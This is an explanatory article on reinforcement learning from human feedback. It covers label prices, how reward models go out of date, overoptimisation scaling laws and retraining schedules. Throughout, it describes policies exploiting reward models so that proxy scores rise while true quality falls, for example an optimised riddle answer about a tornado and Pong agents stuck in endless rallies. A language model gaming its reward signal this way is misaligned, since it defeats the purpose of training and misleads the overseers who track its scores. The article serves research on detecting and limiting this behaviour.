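# Saving human preference labels by retraining the reward model less often

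## The training loop and what each part costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices and scores any response, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The approach became well known in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used it to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots without a hand-written reward function. It is now a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

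The second model, the reward model, is used because human judging is slow and expensive. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a stand-in for human judges that can score new outputs without further annotation. A training run may need scores for millions of responses, and people can judge perhaps thousands. But developers fit the reward model to responses that the language model wrote at one moment, and training then changes how the language model writes. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. The usual remedy is to collect new judgements on the language model's current output, refit the reward model and continue training. Each repetition costs money and often takes weeks, so it matters how many a project needs.

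### One round, step by step

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the 2017 procedure as a loop of three steps: sample new comparisons from the agent's recent behaviour, fit the reward model to them, and train the agent on the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the same loop for language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. One pass through the loop is a round. The first step is worth splitting in two, because sampling responses takes only a little computation, while judging them means paying people.

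**Sampling.** The developer takes a set of prompts, and the language model being fine-tuned answers each one twice. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy. The first round uses a starting policy that has already learned to imitate good written answers through supervised fine-tuning. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that a decent starting policy matters because the usual algorithms struggle to improve a poor one when the number of possible outputs is enormous.

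**Labelling.** A person reads both responses and marks the better one. This judgement is a label, and the labels a developer collects before the next reward model update form a batch.

**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is usually a language model too, with a final layer that outputs one number instead of a choice of next word. To connect those numbers with people's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

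```
P(y1 beats y2 | x) = σ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) )

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the two responses, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the result can be used as a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance.

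Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices that people actually made. The quantity to minimise is the average negative log-likelihood:

```
loss = − (1/N) · Σ log σ( r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻) )
```

N is the number of labels, the sum Σ runs over all of them, and y_i⁺ and y_i⁻ are the responses that the labeller chose and rejected in the i-th pair. If the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, the pair adds 0.13 to the sum. If it scores the chosen response two points lower, the pair adds 2.13, and the fitting procedure pushes the scores towards the correct order.

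Both formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every response's score would change nothing. The scores of two successive reward models therefore do not share a scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, handle this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's responses average zero.

**Optimising the policy.** The policy now produces responses to a fresh supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The common choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which moves the policy in many small steps. What it maximises is normally the score minus a penalty:

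```
R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )
```

π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives response y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely to give a certain response as the starting policy was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this log ratio is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved.

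The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is still reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, counts it as a defining part of the method. It is less clear how much the penalty achieves. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, which would take 0.0003 points off the response in the example. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that true quality, as scored by a simulated judge, depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings, but their evidence suggests that a stronger penalty cannot replace fresh labels.

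### Three counts and two questions

"Training less often" could mean fewer policy updates, fewer retrainings of the reward model, or fewer labels. These counts can differ widely. In each of four rounds, Wolf and colleagues collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained the reward model once and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. In total, they made 24,000 policy updates, trained the reward model four times and collected 4,000 labels.

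Retraining a reward model doesn't require new labels. A developer can refit it to old ones as often as the computing budget allows, and in one of Wolf and colleagues' variants the fourth fit used all 4,000 labels, 3,000 of which came from earlier rounds. Refitting to only old labels probably helps little. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over a set of labels gave the same true quality as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many labels did substantially better. They didn't test refitting after the policy had changed, but their result suggests that the benefit of a round comes mostly from its new labels.

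Retraining requires more labels only when the developer buys a new batch for each round. Whether fewer rounds save labels therefore depends on what the developer holds fixed. R is the number of rounds, c is the price of a label, F is the fixed cost of organising a round, and G is the cost of the round's computation.

```
Fixed batch of n labels per round:   cost = R · (n·c + F + G)
Fixed total of N labels:             cost = N·c + R · (F + G)
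```

With a fixed batch, every round that a project drops saves n labels. The only open issue is how much quality it gives up.

If the total number of labels is fixed, retraining the reward model less often saves computation and coordination but no labels. It may even waste labels, because more of them are spent comparing kinds of responses that the policy no longer produces. At the opposite extreme, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model and the policy incrementally as labels came in. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Their algorithm also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and chooses informative comparisons, so the tenfold gain can't be attributed to frequent updating alone.

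Splitting a fixed number of labels over many rounds can also leave too few to train the first reward model. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, whatever their size. A developer who spreads 4,000 labels evenly over eight rounds would optimise the first policy against a reward model trained on only 500. The threshold comes from experiments with reward models built on GPT-3 and may well be lower for newer ones.

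### What a label costs and how long it takes

Published prices for one human label range from under ten cents to more than ten dollars. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, puts a human preference at around $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, the low end of a range that reaches $1.55. That estimate covers only labour and is derived from a 2022 red-teaming project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. In red-teaming, people try to provoke harmful answers, which is a different job from choosing between two finished responses.

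*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to build preference data for reward models, gives a lower estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Some annotators were researchers on the project who worked without pay, so an outside buyer would probably pay more. Annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair.

That spread in working time explains much of the spread in price. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), 5,000 labels from the crowdwork platform Prolific cost $416, or about $0.083 each, at £9 (roughly $12) an hour. Those workers judged whether single TikTok comments were hate speech, which takes seconds, so preference labels should cost at least that much. At the same wage, a five-minute comparison of two long answers costs $1. A price of $10 would correspond to 50 minutes of crowdwork or, more plausibly, to less of a specialist's time.

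No leading laboratory has disclosed any of these rates. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes collecting this data as among the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that outsiders do not know the mix of human and machine labels used in the latest models.

Lambert says a vendor typically delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and his example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Buyers who need labels in high-demand fields such as math or programming have to reserve them weeks ahead. They should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, while both sides are still settling the instructions, and they hope to see the model improve by week four or five. A six-week contract therefore allows at most six rounds with fresh labels, and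 the first is partly calibration. Labels tend to go stale if the buyer can't use them for training right away.

An in-house team avoids the contract but is not obviously faster. The Skywork project's annotators, fewer than 20 people, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At that pace, a batch of 2,000 takes most of a week. Meanwhile, policy training either pauses or continues against an increasingly outdated reward model.

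Machine labels cost about a hundredth as much as human labels. Banerjee and colleagues paid about $0.01 per sample for helpfulness and $0.02 for summarisation, including generating the conversations and having a judge model vote 32 times on each pair. Synthetic data gave good results for a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, in two of three model families, and never did on summarisation. The experiment used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so its results are relevant to the price of labels but hardly at all to the number of rounds. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise but systematic biases that can carry over to the trained model. He adds that companies still treat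 human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### A small budget

We use Banerjee and colleagues' price of $1.30 per label. The other two costs are our assumptions. Organising a round costs $1,500, which covers a few days of someone's work on instructions, quality checks and restarting the training run. Computation costs $500 a round, for 200 GPU-hours at $2.50 each.

| Plan | Labels | Cost of labels | Organising rounds | Computation | Total |
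|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rounds of 2,000 labels | 10,000 | $13,000 | $7,500 | $2,500 | $23,000 |
| Two rounds, same batch of 2,000 | 4,000 | $5,200 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $9,200 |
| Two rounds, same total of 10,000 | 10,000 | $13,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $17,000 |

Going from five rounds to two saves $13,800 and 6,000 labels if the number of labels per round stays the same, but only $6,000 if the total number of labels stays the same.

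The table assumes that labels are equally useful under every plan, but that is the point in dispute. Five rounds could be worth the extra cost if they made each label more useful. Two rounds with 10,000 labels cost $17,000. On the same budget, five rounds cost $10,000 before any labelling, which leaves $7,000 for about 5,400 labels. The five-round plan is therefore better value only if it reaches the same quality with about 54 per cent of the labels.

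That threshold depends heavily on the price of a label. At $10 a label, five rounds need to save only 6 per cent of the labels to break even. At $0.10 they can't break even however many labels they save, because their overhead alone is $10,000 and the whole two-round plan costs $5,000. Frequent retraining makes most sense where labels are expensive and rounds are cheap. Some online methods update after every few dozen labels. At $2,000 a round, a hundred such updates would cost $200,000, so these methods need a fixed cost per round close to zero, with labellers connected more or less directly to the training run.

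Published budgets tend to omit the cost of a round. The worked example in *Skywork-Reward-V2* covers only labels. It assumes $0.50 per human label, so $50,000 buys either 100,000 human labels or 50,000 human labels and $25,000 worth of machine labels.

### Simulated labellers

Finding out by experiment how many rounds are worthwhile would take far more human labels than any of these plans. Gao and colleagues explain that the differences between training runs are often small, that an accurate estimate of people's preferences needs many labels, and that plotting a trend needs many such estimates. People would have to judge the policy's true quality at many points along the training run, as well as supply the labels for fitting the reward model.

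The researchers replaced the human labellers with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores count as the truth in the experiment. It had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. They sampled pairs of responses and used the gold model to mark the higher-scoring one in each pair. This produced 100,000 labels, a tenth of which they held back for testing. At $1.30 each, the same number of human labels would have cost $130,000. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels, optimised policies against them, and used the gold model again to check whether the policies had really improved.

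The gold model is deliberately much larger than the reward model being trained. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture in full, and that the difference in size imitates this mismatch. Wolf and colleagues follow the same design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a policy of 410 million. They compared many configurations and repeated most of them with eight random seeds. At 4,000 labels a run, a single configuration could use up to 32,000 labels, which would cost more than $40,000 at the same price.

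Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a gold model and always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels contained no random disagreement, whereas people do disagree. When two of the researchers in Banerjee and colleagues' study judged the same 50 comparisons for each task, they agreed on 80 per cent for helpfulness and 60 per cent for summarisation. Label counts from simulated experiments are therefore probably too low for human labellers, and comparisons between training schedules are likely to carry over better than the counts. A gold model also produces labels immediately and at almost no cost, so these studies leave out the weekly deliveries and the fixed cost per round, which partly determine the choice between two rounds and five.

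## How a reward model goes out of date

A reward model normally stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so it gives any particular response the same score throughout a run. But the policy's responses change, because each update moves probability towards text that the starting policy seldom wrote. After enough updates, the reward model is mostly scoring text unlike its training data, and its scores for that text are extrapolations. This distribution shift makes the labels used to train the reward model less useful as the policy changes.

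### From familiar to unfamiliar text

Gao and colleagues illustrate the process with answer length. If the longer answer is always the better one among the responses people labelled, a reward model fitted to those labels will give long answers high scores, and reinforcement learning will lengthen the policy's answers. Past some length, extra words stop helping, but people labelled no answers that long, so the score keeps rising. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

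More labels on the starting policy's answers may not help. Suppose an answer of L hundred words has true quality 4L − L², which peaks at 200 words, and the starting policy writes answers of about 100 words. A reward model that is linear in length will learn a slope of about +2 per hundred words, so it will give a 400-word answer a score of about 9, when the true quality is 0. Another million labels on 100-word answers would only estimate the same line more precisely. Labels on 300-word answers would change the slope to −2.

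Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) interpret overoptimisation as covariate shift under a misspecified reward model, meaning one that cannot represent people's preferences exactly. They argue that with such a model, even unlimited labels from the first policy and unlimited reinforcement learning may not lead to the best policy. They propose reweighting the old labels to suit the current policy. The argument is theoretical, but if it holds, which policy's outputs were labelled can matter as much as the number of labels.

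Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured the decay in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small policies to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger gold model to check the reward model on the policies' new summaries. As KL divergence grew, the reward model's accuracy on those summaries fell towards chance, or 50 per cent. The gold model's score peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 nats and then collapsed, while the reward model's score kept rising.

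Their training algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, makes those that score above the group's average more likely and makes the rest less likely. An error in the score is most harmful when it puts a response on the wrong side of the average, because the update then reinforces a response that it should have suppressed, or the reverse. Ono and colleagues found that the share of responses on the wrong side grew during training. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against reference answers fell from 38 per cent before training to 27 per cent after it.

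If outdated reward models cause part of this loss, updating them should recover some of it. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a policy trained with PPO improved faster on the true reward when the reward model was continually adapted to the policy's latest responses than when the reward model stayed fixed.

### The experiments behind the scaling law

Gao and colleagues wanted to predict how far a policy can move before the decline begins. They used their gold model as the labeller, varied one factor at a time, and trained policies with PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of these runs.

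| Varied | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model size, 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Policy of 1.2 billion, 90,000 labels | Larger reward models gave a higher peak in true quality |
| Number of labels | Reward model of 12 million | More labels gave better true quality and less overoptimisation |
| Policy size, 1.2 billion and 6 billion | Reward model of 12 million, repeated with 3 billion | The larger policy gained less, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence |

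The minimum of about 2,000 labels for a useful reward model comes from these runs. A model that gives each response in a pair a 50 per cent chance of being preferred has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 labels reduced the loss only to 0.686, while training on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Larger reward models improved faster beyond the minimum, but they did not reach it much earlier. The second result contradicted some of the team's other internal findings, and the researchers suggest it may be an artefact of the setup.

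They also ran every comparison with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. This leaves the policy unchanged and makes single cases easy to inspect. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten responses, the 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The reward model's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

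### The law for a single round

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues summarise the average as follows:

```
R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d),    d = √KL
```

R is the gold score relative to the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current and starting policies. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

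The peak follows from setting the derivative to zero:

```
R′(d) = α − β · ln d − β = 0
ln d* = α/β − 1
d*    = exp(α/β − 1)

R(d*) = d* · (α − β · (α/β − 1)) = β · d*
```

The second derivative is −β/d, which is negative for any positive β, so this point is a maximum. The score returns to the starting policy's level when ln d = α/β, where d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.3, round numbers that come from no experiment. Then d* = exp(2.33), or about 10.3.

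| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 786 | 0.00 |

The curve is flat near its top. A policy that stops at half the best distance, d*, still gets 85 per cent of the possible gain, and one that goes to twice that distance gets 61 per cent. Stopping early therefore loses less of the gain than overshooting by the same factor. These percentages hold for any positive β, because the law can also be written as R = βd* · u(1 − ln u), where u is the distance as a fraction of d*.

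The peak is hard to predict because its position and height depend exponentially on α/β. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and raises its height from 3.09 to 5.02. A developer who believed that β was 0.25 when it was 0.3 would keep training to d = 20 and end with a score of about 2.0. Estimating β that closely requires measuring true quality repeatedly during training.

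The two constants seem to capture different kinds of error. Gao and colleagues connect α with noise in the reward model. If the model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high score partly selects for noise. Each extra point of score then brings Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true quality, where X is the quality and Z the noise. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. This noise slows improvement but can't reverse it. The researchers attribute the decline, and most of the β term, to responses outside the training data, so in their extension of the law to several rounds, retraining recovers only that part.

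In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant across reward model sizes, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. A policy can therefore be trained further against a larger reward model before that model becomes unreliable. The effect of the number of labels was less regular, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for it.

The law is an empirical fit with no theory behind it. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it cannot be right close to the starting policy. The researchers tried forms without this flaw, but they fitted or extrapolated worse. The evidence for best-of-n is stronger. The researchers chose the form d(α − βd) using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe number of nats for one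 method is little help in choosing one for the other.

### Why the usual measurements miss the problem

The average score that the reward model gives to the policy's responses is always available during training. Optimisation pushes this score up whether or not the responses improve, so a rising score shows only that the optimiser works. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts and saw the reward climb steadily. Results on most reasoning benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, however, improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

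The reward model's accuracy on held-out labels can't change during the run, because neither the reward model nor the test pairs change. Those pairs come from the same old policy as the training pairs. A reward model that scores 75 per cent on the first day will therefore still score 75 per cent on this test even if its accuracy on the policy's current outputs has fallen to chance.

Held-out accuracy does not reliably predict which reward model will hold up best. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of judge, language models that read two stories and write a verdict, either after reasoning or at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges were used to train policies on fresh pairs of stories, those that answered at once produced the better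 policy at its peak in seven of eight matched settings, according to a gold model of 32 billion parameters. Their policies also lost less between the peak and the end of training, an average of 60 rating points against 130 for policies trained by reasoning judges.

The researchers also compared successive versions of one reasoning judge, and a version with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 per cent. More training had apparently made the judge better at the old pairs but worse at the new ones, though the study did not directly measure accuracy on the new ones. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the problem may not come from reasoning itself.

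The gold model in this study may have gone out of date too. The researchers fitted it to Reddit votes on human-written stories, where it agreed with the votes 79 per cent of the time. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. When a second, larger judge model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it agreed with the gold model in only 42 of 80 cases. Every simulated study shares this weakness to some degree, because a gold model is itself a reward model with its own training data and can miss a decline that people would notice.

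The most direct way to check whether a reward model is out of date is to have people compare pairs of responses from the current policy and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. With 400 new pairs, the estimated agreement rate is accurate to within about five percentage points. At $1.30 a label, this costs $520, and the labels can also be used to train the next reward model. Because labellers disagree with each other, the sign of an outdated reward model is a fall in agreement since the start of the run, not a rate below 100 per cent.

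### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the labels themselves, by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with the reward model's score replaced by an implicit score:

```
implicit score(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )
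```

Here β is again the strength of the pull towards the starting policy, not the constant in the scaling law. Staleness can still be a problem, even though no separate model supplies scores during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven settings of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. When the pull towards the starting policy was weak, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the labels and then got worse. The decline was smallest with IPO, and its largest model showed little or none.

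Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence that win rate rises and then falls as d grows than that the formula's logarithmic term is correct.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the labels constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and one labeller prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is then lowest when the policy treats these two responses equally. The policy can do this by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving both zero and always producing the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny part of the possible responses, so they leave many such gaps. The researchers confirmed in a small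 artificial environment that all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

Here too, accuracy was no use as a warning sign, because within each model size the accuracy of the implicit score had no visible relation to the quality of the policy. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. So a direct method removes the need for a separate reward model, but it still requires labels on current responses.

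### Larger policies and newer tests

Most of this evidence comes from policies under 10 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues tested policies from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, the largest size in this evidence. When trained against the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the smallest policy gained an average of 4.4 per cent across three reasoning benchmarks and the largest gained 1.9 per cent. The researchers suspect that inaccurate reward models explain the smaller gain. But a larger policy also starts from a higher level and has less left to gain, and they had no gold model to separate the two explanations. Gao and colleagues' larger policy also gained less than their smaller one, and did not exploit the reward model any more.

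The review *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues based their finding on only two policy sizes. Raychev and colleagues tried four. Against a fixed reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the 8-billion policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion policy around step 320, while the 0.6- and 1.7-billion policies were still near their best when the recorded training ended, at about step 460. With judges that answered without reasoning first, larger policies did better. Larger policies may therefore make some reward models go out of date sooner, but this doesn't hold in general. The comparison with Gao and colleagues is also inexact, because they located the peak by KL divergence rather than training step.

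Rafailov and colleagues' results appear to contradict this, since their 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than their 1-billion model. But in direct methods the policy is also the implicit reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The policy and reward model also grow together when developers build both from the same base model. In Ono and colleagues' standard training runs on summarisation, a 1-billion policy raised its win rate only from 16 to 21 per cent, while a 3-billion policy went from 36 to 90 per cent, though the two runs also used different model families and gold models. On AlpacaFarm, the 3-billion policy's win rate fell from 48 to 42 per cent.

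The number of labels, which Gao and colleagues left without a formula, now has a candidate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 labels. They found that the best achievable gain in gold score follows

```
peak gain ≈ a + b · √(ln M)
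```

where M is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. This form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when labels were free of noise. For the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

Under this formula, going from 2,000 to 20,000 labels adds 0.39b to the peak. Going from 20,000 to 200,000 adds slightly less, 0.35b, and requires ten times as many additional labels. The pattern held when the researchers added realistic noise that reversed a third of the labels.

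Their theory also limits how far the policy should move. In a simplified model where response qualities follow a normal distribution, the possible gain is at most

```
σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )
```

K is the KL divergence allowed, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. Collecting ten times as many labels raises that threshold by only about 2.3 nats. Adding labels from one policy therefore extends the reward model's useful range very slowly, which is a reason to spend some of the labelling budget on responses from a later policy.

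The 2,000-label minimum probably doesn't apply to newer base models, because the curve fits from 600 labels upwards, which leaves little room for a flat stretch below 2,000. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n selection and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, always using responses from one fixed policy. They did not train a policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

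Some reward models stay reliable during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run of 100 training steps in which a judge model scored answers from a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers could check all 25,600 answers against a key hidden from the judge. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and the error showed no sign of growing. A run of 100 steps is short, though, and the 8-billion-parameter policy in Raychev and colleagues' experiment was still improving at that point. The tasks also had definite right answers, which probably gives a policy fewer ways to get a higher score than it deserves than writing summaries or stories would.

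## Retraining schedules used in practice

Developers have retrained reward models on schedules ranging from continuous updates within one training run to two updates in a whole project. In offline training, the developer collects every label before policy training begins. Periodic training collects labels in several large rounds, and online training collects them in small batches while the policy is still learning. Research teams use these terms inconsistently. OpenAI called its large rounds "offline" in 2020, and Anthropic called fairly similar ones "online" in 2022.

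OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind described their retraining schedules in some detail between 2017 and 2022. The systems are now outdated, but the teams explained their reasons, and in three cases they compared fresh labels with old ones.

### Continuous labelling in games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran policy training, labelling and reward fitting in parallel. The reward model trained continuously as labels came in, so there were no separate retraining rounds. People watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. The team used 700 human labels for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

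Labelling was fastest at the beginning. For Atari, the team first collected 500 labels on the play of an untrained agent. The rate of labelling then fell with the number of frames played, T, roughly as follows:

```
rate ∝ 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)
```

After five million frames, the labelling rate is half its starting value. Over 50 million frames, the formula puts about 75 per cent of these later labels in the first half. The team wanted a good reward model from the start, but also needed labels later, when the agent reached situations it had never seen before.

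Christiano and colleagues tested whether the later labels mattered by training agents only on labels collected at the beginning. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. The agents did badly because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The researchers concluded that feedback has to be given throughout training. The Atari agents in this test had 5,000 labels instead of 5,500, but a gap that small is unlikely to explain such behaviour.

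The Pong test is harsher than what a language model normally faces, because the early labels covered an untrained agent that played more or less at random, whereas a language model usually starts out writing competent answers. The result shows that offline labels can fail badly, but it is a poor guide to how much performance they lose on text.

Continuous labelling also relied on contractors starting on time. They booked slots in a shared spreadsheet and were allowed to start up to 10 minutes early or late for robotics and 30 minutes for Atari. When one contractor departed from the usual schedule, a simulated robot called Hopper progressed irregularly. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of program-generated labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40 per cent fewer of the program's labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected uneven timing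 was one cause, since a burst of labels covers only a narrow part of what the agent does.

### Twenty reward models in one run

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In some tasks the policy continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and in others it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. Labellers chose the best of four responses, so each label carries more information than a choice between two.

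The team fixed in advance how many labels it wanted at each point of training. Before the policy produced its n-th response, the number due was

```
l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/T)²)
```

where N₀ is the number of labels collected before policy training, N is the final number, and T is the total number of responses, here two million. Training paused if the labellers fell behind. Offline training is the special case in which N₀ equals N.

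Halfway through, n/T is ½, which gives

```
l = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − ¼) = N₀ + 0.75 · (N − N₀)
```

Labelling starts at twice its average rate and falls linearly to zero, so three quarters of the labels beyond the initial set are due by the halfway point.

The team trained a first reward model before policy training and retrained it 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts. Because labels arrive faster early on, the retrainings bunch together early too. Suppose that 10,000 of 60,000 labels come first, and that the 19 retrainings divide the other 50,000 into 20 equal parts:

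| Policy training completed | Share of later labels due | Total labels due | Retrainings completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 19,500 | 3 |
| 25% | 44% | 31,875 | 8 |
| 50% | 75% | 47,500 | 15 |
| 75% | 94% | 56,875 | 18 |
| 100% | 100% | 60,000 | 19 |

In this example, the first retraining comes after about 51,000 responses and the last after about 1.55 million. The final reward model then scores the remaining 450,000. This schedule is reasonable if the policy changes most at the beginning, but the longest stretch without an update comes at the end, when the policy may be furthest from where it started.

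### What online labels gained

With 60,000 labels for each policy, labellers preferred the online policy's summary to the offline policy's for 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles, according to the paper's table of human evaluations, although its introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit. The researchers also found that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels each, the two methods were practically equal, at 50 to 50 for cheerfulness and 52 to 48 in favour of online labels for description.

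The advantage of online labels on summaries is less certain than it looks. Each comparison used 1,024 articles, so sampling error is only about three percentage points, but results vary much more between training runs. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time. The extra labels are unlikely to have done harm, so chance differences between runs can apparently be nearly as large as the benefit of online labels. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the online policy's lead on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, may be largely noise, since the expense of human labellers limited repeat runs. However, human evaluators preferred the online policy on both datasets.

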